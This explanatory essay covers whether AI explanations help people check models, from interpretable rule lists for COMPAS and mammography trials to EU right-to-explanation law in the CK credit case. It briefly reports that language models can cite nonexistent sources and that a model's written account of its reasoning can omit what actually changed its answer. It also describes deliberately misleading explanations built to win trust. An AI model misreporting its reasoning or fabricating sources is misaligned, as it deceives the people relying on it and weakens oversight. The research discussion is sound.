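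One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The model rated this false. A document showed that the claim came from a truncated quotation. According to the omitted part, a windmill at a good site could repay the energy in three years or less. A reader could confirm the verdict from the full quotation without knowing anything about the model.

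Participants used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. Counting "more research" as the correct response to a wrong verdict, they chose correctly about 69% of the time, while accepting every verdict would have been right 50% of the time. Participants who saw written reasons for the verdict used 39.5% of the wrong ones, compared with 32.1% for those who saw reasons for the model's uncertainty and 35.5% for those who saw neither. These differences were not statistically significant, so written reasons did not noticeably increase overreliance here, although they had with the moles.

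The documents may be the reason, but every group had them, so the experiment can't test that. Participants could also refuse a verdict more easily than in the mole study, because they could ask for more research without giving their own answer.

Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Written reasons seem to have replaced some of this reading. Participants who saw no reasons opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 55% to 57% for those who did. People who trusted the model more also tended to rely more on its explanations and less on the documents, though these links were weak, so the people who most need to check the model may be the least likely to do it.

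Conditions are less favourable outside an experiment. Warren and colleagues had selected the documents and told participants to treat them as reasonably reliable. Ordinary readers have to judge a source themselves, and a language model may cite one that doesn't exist. Readers also have to leave the page to check a source, and in earlier studies that provided links, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on them. Participants in the fact-checking study wanted to know where the documents came from, and without that information some took statistics as a sign of quality.

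In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in 23 experienced trivia players, who teamed up with AI systems in tournaments. In one part of the game, each team agreed on its own answer before seeing two AI suggestions with reasons. Reasons that cited specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But the features that made players trust a reason, such as quotations, were not the best predictors of whether the AI was right.

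### Reading the reason and testing the model

The guideline on adenosine would be just as relevant if the model had found it by accident, or had chosen verapamil for some other reason and added the citation afterwards. A physician who reads the guideline and knows that her patient has asthma has good grounds for avoiding adenosine. A written reason can support a decision in this way if it makes a claim about the world that the reader can check, and if she knows enough to judge whether the conclusion follows from it. The lay people in the mole study could check the claim about asymmetry but didn't know enough to judge whether the conclusion followed.

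A written reason is much weaker evidence for a claim about the model itself. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to order its waiting list, and a patient suspects that her age has moved her down. The model may write that it considered only the severity of her condition. That sentence is itself generated text, and the hint experiments show that such accounts can leave out what changed the answer. A better test is to run the case again with only her age changed.

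*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates tests of this kind. In one test, Google's Gemma model was given a short piece of code that picks a random number. In 26 of 30 attempts, it said the code would return values from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggests a range but has no effect on the calculation. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. This showed that the names had misled the model, without relying on the model's own account.

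Looking inside the network was less useful. Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools that translate a model's internal values into descriptions people can read, and asked another AI system to predict which changes to a prompt would alter the model's answer. The system did no better with the tools than with the conversation alone. An experimental investigation that tries 5 to 15 changes costs about one or two dollars. The hospital could easily afford that for the patient who asks about her age, but she can't run the test herself unless the hospital gives her access to the same model and its instructions.

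## The proposal to require interpretable models for high-stakes decisions

The patient on the waiting list would not have to test the hospital's model if she could read it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build readable models whenever errors can do serious harm, and proposes two rules to bring this about.

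Under the stronger rule, nobody could use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. The weaker rule would let developers keep selling black boxes but require them to report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task. A hospital might then learn that a black box is right in 84% of cases and a points score in 83.5%, and decide that half a percentage point doesn't justify giving up a model its doctors can check.

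Despite the paper's title, even the stronger of the two rules allows black boxes wherever they are more accurate. But after years of work in medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance, Rudin had never come across a high-stakes problem that needed one.

### Three facts instead of 130

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The calculation takes more than 130 factors, and the company that sells it keeps the formula secret. The alternative is a list of rules that needs only a person's age, sex and number of prior offences. One version reads:

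1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. If the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. If the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

A program called CORELS learned these rules from court records. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), which Rudin co-wrote, explains the method. CORELS looks for the list with the lowest cost, where

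cost = share of people misclassified + 0.005 × number of rules.

With 6,217 people to learn from, an extra rule has to correct at least about 31 mistakes to be worth adding. The program can prove that large groups of rule lists don't contain the best one, so it skips them. It found the best list for these records in under a minute.

The records cover 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, whom COMPAS scored in 2013 and 2014. Within two years, 46% of them faced a new charge. The researchers split the records into ten parts, trained CORELS on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing. They counted a COMPAS score of 5 or more out of 10 as predicting a new charge. On average, the CORELS rules were correct for about 66.5% of people and COMPAS for about 66.0%. Results varied by almost two percentage points from one part to the next, so the two are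 effectively tied. Neither is very good, since predicting "no new charge" for everyone would have been right 54% of the time.

The test favours the rules somewhat, because CORELS learned from people in the same county, while experts designed COMPAS for wider use. Turning COMPAS's ten-point score into a yes or no also discards information. Still, it is hard to see what a court gains from the other 127 factors, and they create more chances for mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one error. With three entries the figure is about 3%, though each entry then counts for more.

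A 20-year-old man with no record can see that the rules flag him for his age and sex, and that they would stop doing so on his 21st birthday. He can argue that a court shouldn't hold either fact against him. The judge can see that the rules don't account for how serious the current charge is. According to Rudin, COMPAS doesn't account for this either, and many judges may not know it.

The rules don't use race, yet they wrongly flag Black people more often than white people, as COMPAS does. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* suggests this is because the Black people in these records tended to be younger and had more recorded crimes, 4.4 on average compared with 2.6. Anyone who reads the rules can see how those differences lead to different predictions. Whether that is fair is a separate question, but people can refer to the rules when they argue about it.

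Rudin infers from COMPAS's documentation that people could read the model if the company published it, so it is a black box only because it is secret. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against secrecy, but weaker evidence against models that are too complex to read. Against complex models, Rudin cites other studies in which simple methods predicted reoffending about as well as complex ones.

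### Explanations that match the model and still mislead

Rudin objects to letting companies keep their black boxes and publish post-hoc explanations instead, because such explanations must be wrong somewhere. A completely faithful explanation would be identical to the model, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are.

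This does not follow, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. "With $1,000 less debt, you would have got the loan" is exactly true if the lender reran the model with only that change and the loan was approved. Still, agreement between an explanation and a model is poor evidence that they use the same factors. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal record in these data, so COMPAS may have produced the same scores without using race.

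The reverse can also happen and is more worrying. Suppose two facts about a person always have the same value, and a model uses only the one it shouldn't. An explanation that names only the other fact will match the model's decision in every case. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove a result along these lines and then test whether such explanations fool people.

The researchers first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about defendants a model for bail decisions should use. The students most wanted it to use previous jail terms and missed court dates, and most wanted it to leave out race and gender. The researchers then built a set of rules that did the opposite, along with three explanations of the rules. Each explanation gave the same decision as the rules for 97% to 99% of defendants. Forty-one of the students saw either the rules or one explanation, and said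 whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Second explanation | No | No | 70% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is far too large to be due to chance. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations and not causes.

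Lakkaraju and Bastani set out to mislead, so their experiment can't show how often ordinary explanations mislead by accident. It does show that a company with something to hide could publish a misleading explanation that scores extremely well on the usual measure of quality. Letting people ask their own questions may help. When six other students could explore several explanations, including one of how the model treated different races, only one student trusted the model.

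Here, seeing the real model lowered the students' trust, and by their own standards they were right to trust it less. That loss of trust also gives companies a reason to prefer secrecy. The students turned against a model as soon as they saw that it used gender, and the Broward County rules use sex too. The students might well have rejected those rules while accepting an equally accurate program they couldn't read.

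### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate. Her claim mainly concerns tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of arrests. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead, and interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes. On data about New York's electricity grid, different algorithms were within 1% of each other. Reading the results and correcting errors in the data produced larger gains. The pneumonia figures fit the same pattern.

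Rudin also argues from theory that, because any set of data is finite, many different models may fit it almost equally well. The larger and more varied this set of models is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. This explains why good simple models might be common, but doesn't guarantee one for a particular task. Rudin admits that finding one can take a lot of computing and expert time, and that many organisations have nobody with the training to do it.

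Equally accurate models can disagree about individuals, as the tree and the rules for one diagnosis did. Two models that are each right about 66% of people could disagree about as many as 68% of them, if they never made a mistake about the same person. Even CORELS did not always produce the same list. In about three of the ten training runs, the list had an extra rule flagging people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences, so whether a 24-year-old with two prior offences was flagged as a risk depended on which nine-tenths of the records the program was trained on. Black boxes have this problem too, but a defendant's lawyer has a better chance of noticing it in a list of rules.

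The proposal is harder to apply to images, because a few rules about individual pixels can't classify them. Rudin points to neural networks that compare parts of a new image with typical parts of training images. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of known sparrows. The prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities, so the explanation is part of the calculation. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on.

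Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, thinks this moderate kind of interpretability suits medicine better than insisting on simple models, which may not be feasible there. But calling it "interpretable" stretches the word, because a doctor can see that the network rated two patches of tissue as similar, but not in what respect. Nicolson and colleagues tested a fetal ultrasound program that made such comparisons, and the comparisons did not significantly improve clinicians' estimates.

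Rudin's evidence also predates tabular foundation models, networks that developers train on a very large number of tables and then apply to a new one. If these models outperform interpretable ones on hospital records, the stronger rule will apply to fewer medical decisions. The weaker rule would still be useful, because it would make developers publish the comparison.

### What a doctor can share with a patient

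The choice of treatment depends partly on what the patient values. A doctor who can't give reasons for a program's recommendation can't discuss it with the patient, and can only ask her to accept it. Grote cites the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, among others, for the worry that opaque models will bring back paternalism, in which doctors decide on their patients' behalf.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reply that the problem is a lack of choice, not opacity. Suppose a program recommends the treatment that prolongs life the most, but the patient cares more about avoiding suffering. Understanding the program would not help her if it offered only one treatment. A ranked list of treatments with their risks and side effects would help, even if it came from a black box, and the doctor would then have to explain the treatments rather than the algorithm.

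That seems right about values, but patients also contribute facts. If the woman with heart failure mentions that she stopped taking a drug last month, the doctor needs to know whether the 34% already reflects this. A list of the program's inputs and the data entered for her would show that. To find out how much stopping the drug changes the result, the doctor needs either a readable model or a way to change the entry and run the program again. Taking part in the decision therefore requires access to how the model behaves, which is less than Rudin's stronger rule requires.

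Even Grote, who favours interpretable models, doesn't want doctors to give patients an explanation of each output. Interpreting charts and statistics would burden patients too much. Grote would rather have the doctor or a consent form tell them in general terms how the model works.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies people's moods. Grote cites the philosopher Alex John London, among others, for the view that medicine should judge AI by the same standard. On this view, a model's opacity is acceptable if tests show that the model is reliable and benefits patients. Preferring a less accurate model because people can understand it would mean more missed diagnoses.

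The history of medicine gives this view some support. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because of a plausible theory of how the disease spreads. They could explain what they were doing, but the explanation was wrong, and trials later showed that smaller operations worked as well.

Durán and Jongsma, like Jacovi and Miller, would trust an opaque model on the basis of tests, a good record and experts' judgement. They add checks that the model's answers don't depend on arbitrary modelling choices. But they stress that a justified belief doesn't settle what to do. If a reliable program predicts that a premature baby will develop sepsis, two doctors can both accept the prediction, yet one may give antibiotics at once and the other may wait for symptoms because of the drugs' side effects.

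Durán and Jongsma also argue that explaining one program with another leaves the second program unexplained. This is a good objection to post-hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to a model that consists of three written rules, which can be understood without a second program. At one point they call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of their paper.

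Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues make a narrower objection. They argue that explanations may help people study a model's overall behaviour, but not its decision about one patient, because users often can't tell whether the explanation of that decision makes sense. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) sets out this objection and responds to it. Ghassemi also co-authored the proposal by Afroogh and colleagues to have experts verify a model's outputs. She and Rudin agree that post-hoc explanations are a poor basis for trusting individual decisions, but differ on whether to replace them with readable models or with better testing. Kawamleh argued in 2023 against explainability requirements in health care.

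Cinà and colleagues answer that Ghassemi's objection applies mostly to images, where a highlighted patch could be important for many reasons. "Glucose" in a patient's record has a clear meaning, so a doctor can consider whether it should have counted. They also reject the comparison with drugs, arguing that a model is more like an X-ray machine, which hospitals let only specialists operate because somebody has to recognise when it is failing. Hospitals can also both test models and understand them. Trials are slow and expensive, and developers who can see that a model relies on something medically absurd can discard it before starting one.

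### A trial of software that nobody can read

The best evidence for judging models by their results comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, as Lund University describes it, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious spots. Two radiologists read the mammograms with high scores, and one read the rest. The software is a neural network, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

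Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, brings together the results of the trial's three published analyses:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

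The software also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Demonstrating this clear benefit did not require following the network's reasoning.

It is less clear how much the women gained. The third row of the table follows from the first two, since 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) is about 80.5%, so most of its improvement comes from the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women that radiologists found at screening. Cancers found between screenings fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, which could be chance. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found later, and some might never have caused harm. As Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure unnecessary diagnoses or deaths.

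The network's output included no reasons, but the radiologists could easily check part of it. They could look at each marked spot and judge it for themselves, much as people in the maze experiment could check whether a coloured line crossed a wall. The trial compared two complete ways of working, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the marks and how much from sending the riskier mammograms to two readers.

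*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* shows why the setting matters. Half of the 758 mammograms in its test came from women with cancer, a far higher share than in real screening, but the researchers had set up the AI for ordinary screening. With AI support, radiologists found fewer of the cancers (75%, compared with 81% without it) but correctly cleared more of the other women (86%, compared with 67%). Results from such an artificial test don't undermine the Swedish trial, but they mean that a hospital should test a program under the conditions in which it will use it.

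### When conditions change after the test

Grote argues that the comparison with drugs fails here, because a trial's findings about a drug carry over to new hospitals much better than findings about a model's accuracy do. Another hospital may use different cameras, label its data differently or treat different patients. Grote cites networks that recognised Covid-19 in chest X-rays very accurately, but partly by relying on text, image edges or the position of patients' shoulders. Sánchez describes a sepsis model already in use that had an AUC of only 0.63 (guessing would get 0.5) when researchers tested it independently.

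Supporters of testing can respond by testing more widely. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports results from five screening services with different patients and procedures. The AI program found 9.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.5 for the first human reader, and continued to perform well at all five services. It would also have called back slightly more women, 6.5% instead of 5.5%.

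Testing the program in many places accounts for differences that already exist. A hospital has to keep monitoring the program to detect problems caused by later changes, and this can take a long time because a cancer that the program misses today may not show up for two years.

People who can read a model may be able to act sooner. Suppose the police in Broward County start charging minor offences that they used to ignore. People's records will grow even though their behaviour hasn't changed, and the third rule will flag more of them. A defence lawyer who knows about the new policy can predict this from the rule before there are any figures. But someone who hasn't heard of the policy won't learn about it from the rule.

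Rudin is more optimistic than the evidence allows. One network for detecting pneumonia had learned to rely on the word "portable" on X-rays, which indicated the type of machine. Rudin claims that this problem would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, or even with a post-hoc explanation. Yet clinicians in the Michigan trial saw heat maps that highlighted bones and still followed the biased model, and most of the data scientists in Kaur's study did not question a spike at age 38.

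### Deciding that two models are equally good

The Swedish trial didn't include an interpretable model, so it doesn't contradict either of Rudin's rules, but it does show how hard the stronger one would be to apply. Suppose somebody builds an interpretable network that is as accurate as the Swedish software on stored mammograms. If that counts as equal performance, screening services would have to replace software that performed well in a large randomised trial with a network that no radiologist has used. If the network first has to do equally well in a trial of its own, few developers could afford to run one, and the rule would hardly ever apply.

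Accuracy on stored data is also a poor guide to how well people decide with a model. Sánchez cites a trial in which the language model GPT-4 scored 92% on diagnostic cases by itself, while physicians scored 76% with it and 74% without it. In principle, a less accurate model could lead to better decisions. Suppose a black box is right in 90 of 100 cases and doctors always follow it. If a readable model is right in 88, but doctors correct three of its 12 errors and reject none of its correct answers, they will be right in 91. It is doubtful that they would correct those errors, because people in the apartment experiments corrected large mistakes less when they could see the formula.

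The stronger rule is easier to defend for predicting reoffending or credit risk, where the black box usually has not been tested in a trial and can be compared with an interpretable model on the same records. However, companies can hardly charge for each use of a model that consists of three published rules, and Rudin concedes that applying the requirement too broadly might drive them out of fields where their models would do some good. The paper suggests paying developers a lump sum for a model and then releasing it to the public.

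The weaker rule is much less burdensome and would also suit medicine. However, the company selling the black box would also build the interpretable model used for comparison, and would have an incentive to build a bad one. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to keep companies honest, but critics need data. Researchers could compare a three-rule model with COMPAS only because ProPublica had published the records from Broward County. The weaker rule would therefore work much better if companies also had to let outsiders test other models on the same data.

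## A refused phone contract and the legal right to an explanation

Rudin's two rules would bind the companies that build models. European law mostly lets developers choose a model's form and instead gives the people affected by the model a right to an explanation. The leading ruling on that right concerns a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a phone contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about how it had assessed her. The company went to court, arguing that a protected trade secret meant it did not have to tell her anything more than it already had.

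The Court of Justice of the European Union recounts in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the company had told CK only her score and that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that nobody could work out from this how the company had predicted her behaviour. There were also clear signs that the information was false, since it showed that CK had very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal had rated her unable to pay €10 a month.

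CK had won, but she still got no explanation. She asked the City of Vienna, the responsible authority, to enforce the order. The city refused because it thought the company had told her enough, although the company had added nothing since the order. She then took the city to the Administrative Court in Vienna.

### What the expert thought she was owed

That court had to decide exactly what the company must hand over, and appointed an expert to advise it. The expert's minimum list was:

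- the personal data that the company had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula for the score
- the value that she had received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data get the same value, for example whether all ages from 25 to 34 count equally.

CK could have used these to recalculate her own score. But many formulas can produce the same number for one person, so a matching result would not prove that she had the real one. The expert therefore also wanted a list of the scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, since a false formula is much less likely to fit a year of scores.

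The list would have exposed other people's data and probably the company's trade secret. In February 2022, the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this information European law required the company to disclose.

### The rights in the data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since 2018. Article 22 bars companies and authorities from subjecting people to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person give her point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

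Article 15 of the GDPR gives her a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and not binding by itself, so lawyers argued for years about whether the regulation gave people a right to have individual decisions explained.

The word "solely" also leaves a gap. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation. The rule does not apply unless the employee merely rubber-stamps the recommendation. The Court of Justice closed part of this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the business receiving the score relies heavily on it. A credit agency may therefore owe a customer an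 explanation even though another company turned her down. CK's case had been on hold for a year while the court dealt with SCHUFA's.

### The procedure actually applied

The court ruled on 27 February 2025 that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The court's main reason was that people can't effectively give their point of view or contest a decision if they don't understand why it went against them, which applies whether or not explanations increase trust.

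The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement that explanations be faithful. A post-hoc explanation that reproduces CK's score but lists the wrong factors would not meet it. The company also can't use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse.

According to the Court of Justice's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company's explanation must let her understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company does not always have to disclose its full algorithm. For a credit profile, the court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company had produced both a very good rating and a bad one, it would have to explain the difference.

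The expert had wanted CK to be able to check the explanation, but the court was mainly concerned that she understand it. The Vienna judges had asked whether the information must be full enough for her to verify it. The court's ruling requires the company to describe the procedure it actually used, but not to give her the means to prove that the description is accurate. She can check her personal data under a separate part of Article 15. If the data are correct but the company misdescribes how it used them, she will probably need an authority or a judge to find out.

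Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business secret. The court held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The person should still receive some information.

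So a judge could read the formula, confirm that the explanation matches it, and give CK only the explanation. This is sensible, since few customers could check a formula themselves. But the judge or authority needs the skills to check it, and the Vienna court needed an expert even to decide what to ask for.

### Two explanations that fail and one that should pass

Suppose that Dun & Bradstreet scores people by points and that the operator accepts customers with at least 600. The figures are invented.

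One explanation could read: "We calculated your score from socio-demographic data, which we weighted equally." This fails because CK can't tell which data the company used or what difference they made. A page with a formula and 40 coefficients fails too, even if every number is right.

This one would probably pass:

> You scored 560 points, and the operator required 600. Everyone starts at 650. We took off 10 points for your age, 20 for your address and 30 for each of your two moves in the past three years. If you had moved once, you would have scored 590 and still been refused. If you had not moved, you would have scored 620 and been accepted.

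If CK has lived in the same flat for ten years, she can see that the company has confused her with somebody else and prove it with her lease. If she did move twice, she can argue that moving house is a poor sign of whether someone will pay €10 a month. The explanation helps her with both kinds of dispute that Buijsman distinguishes, those about facts and those about reasoning.

It is easy to write because the invented model is a points score. For a complicated model, a true statement about what would have changed the result can still mislead. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and tells her that she would have got it with $14,000 in the account. She finds a way to earn $5,000 more a year, saves for two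 years and applies again.

By then she is 34 and has a higher income, whereas the bank's statement was about her at her earlier age and income. The model might refuse her again because of either change, or even because she has saved more than $14,000. Complex models can behave this way. In one model that Günther and colleagues plot, increasing a person's working hours beyond the suggested number turns an acceptance back into a refusal.

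They propose adding a card that states the conditions under which the advice holds. In their example, based on German credit data, an applicant without savings is advised to save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, saving more would also work, but only if she does not open a checking account. A new job or more dependants could also change the result. The card might also help her contest the decision, since she could reasonably ask why opening an ordinary bank account might lead the lender to refuse her a loan. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether applicants understand such cards.

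Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, doubts that technical explanations give consumers much to act on. If a bank tells a 55-year-old that it would have accepted her at 50, she can't change her age. Górski wants the right to an explanation to also include a legal justification. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive, for instance, requires lenders to base their assessments on relevant and accurate information about a person's finances. Under Górski's proposal, a lender that marked people down for moving house would have to explain why this is relevant.

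That would be a useful addition, because a customer who knows that a factor counted still doesn't know whether the lender was allowed to use it. But it can't replace a faithful explanation. A lender could easily write a good justification for a decision it had made on other grounds.

### What Article 86 adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a second right to an explanation. Article 86 applies to decisions made about people on the basis of output from high-risk AI systems for the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement, but not critical infrastructure. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

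The duty to explain falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human took a real part, so it would help a loan applicant even if a bank employee thought carefully about the AI's recommendation before agreeing with it.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so CK would still rely on the GDPR. Górski argues that it doesn't apply to credit scoring at all, because the Consumer Credit Directive already entitles borrowers to an explanation of the logic and effects of an automated assessment. This argument is plausible for loans, but a phone contract may not count as credit under that directive.

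Article 86 may also require less than the GDPR, because it doesn't mention the logic involved. A deployer might try to satisfy it by writing that an AI score counted heavily and that the main elements of the decision were the score and the applicant's income. The applicant would then know that the score mattered but not why hers was low. The deployer may not know either, unless the company that built the system has explained it.

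Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly, and to provide instructions containing the information deployers need to do so. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

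Articles 13 and 14 do not ban black-box models. A neural network with good instructions might comply, even where Rudin's stronger rule would forbid it. The people the system affects can't use these articles to demand an explanation, because the articles concern what developers owe to deployers. The assumption behind Article 14 is also optimistic, since the heat maps in the Michigan trial did little to help clinicians resist the biased models.

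### When Article 86 applies

Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, lawmakers postponed the duties on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, but they did not postpone Article 86.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed Article 113, which sets the dates of application. It postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 14. No exception in Article 113 covers Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so the general date still applies to it.

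| Right or duty | Date |
|---|---|
| GDPR right to an explanation of solely automated decisions | Since 25 May 2018 |
| Article 86 | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 13 and 14, for uses listed in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14, for AI in regulated products (Annex I) | From 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |

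Article 86 may not be usable yet. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that it follows the timetable for high-risk systems and so will have no practical effect until December 2027. There are two good arguments for this view. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections.

The other argument comes from Article 111. If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the high-risk rules begin to apply, the Act binds its operators only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Read literally, this exempts every such system in use today, since that date is still in the future. Many would remain exempt after 2027 unless they were redesigned. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless.

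A person seeking an explanation could answer that the exemption exists mainly to give developers time, as the amending regulation's preamble suggests, and that explaining a decision doesn't require redesigning a system. Courts will have to decide whether that argument succeeds.

She may also not know that there is anything to ask about. Under Article 26, deployers must tell people when they use a high-risk system listed in Annex III to make or help make decisions about them, but that duty has been postponed too.

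### Fraud detection in the Netherlands

An earlier case against a government also concerned people who didn't know that a system had assessed them. The Dutch state used a program called SyRI (System Risk Indication) to look for benefit and tax fraud. It combined records from different public bodies on matters such as work, housing, debts and education, and flagged people who seemed worth investigating. A flag was not proof of fraud and did not stop anyone's benefits by itself.

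The state kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people could otherwise adapt their behaviour to avoid detection. It had no duty to tell people that SyRI had flagged them. Several civil society organisations and a trade union federation sued.

On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the use of SyRI too opaque and hard to verify to justify the intrusion. The state had used the program in poorer neighbourhoods, and the judges could not check whether it discriminated against residents. The government did not appeal.

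CK sought an explanation of one decision, while the organisations in the SyRI case wanted to end a whole system. They succeeded without learning how the model worked, because they could use its secrecy as an argument. So people can sometimes contest a system successfully without understanding it. The organisations could do this because they were challenging the law behind SyRI, which the state had to justify. A person who wanted to show only that SyRI was wrong about her would have needed to know the basis for its result.

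In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita (2023) argues that explanations should also cover why an organisation developed and introduced a system. The reasons for choosing the neighbourhoods that SyRI searched may have mattered more to their residents than any individual score.

### Feeling fairly treated

Yurrita also objects that most studies test explanations in isolation, and argues that their effect on people's sense of fairness should be studied together with the right to contest. Yurrita and colleagues did this in an experiment from the same year, *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They asked 267 people to judge a loan procedure, and varied whether it came with explanations, human oversight and a way to contest the decision.

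Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) suggests that the mere presence of human oversight may not be enough. In a later experiment with 223 people, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) found that the human decision-maker's profile affected how able and honest people thought the decision-maker was, which in turn affected how fair the decision seemed. The type of model and the source of the data had no such effect. People may therefore want to know who will review their case.

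These results fit the idea that explanations and appeals serve different purposes. But the participants judged hypothetical procedures and did not have to win an appeal. A bank could get the same good ratings by offering appeals and rejecting all of them. People can also perceive a decision as fair when it isn't, for example after seeing one of Lakkaraju and Bastani's explanations that left out race and gender.

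A stronger test would give people a mix of correct and wrong refusals, explain the reasons to only half of the people, and let everyone appeal to a reviewer who can change the result. The researchers could then compare how many wrong refusals each group got reversed and how much time each group wasted contesting correct ones.

### What CK needed besides an explanation

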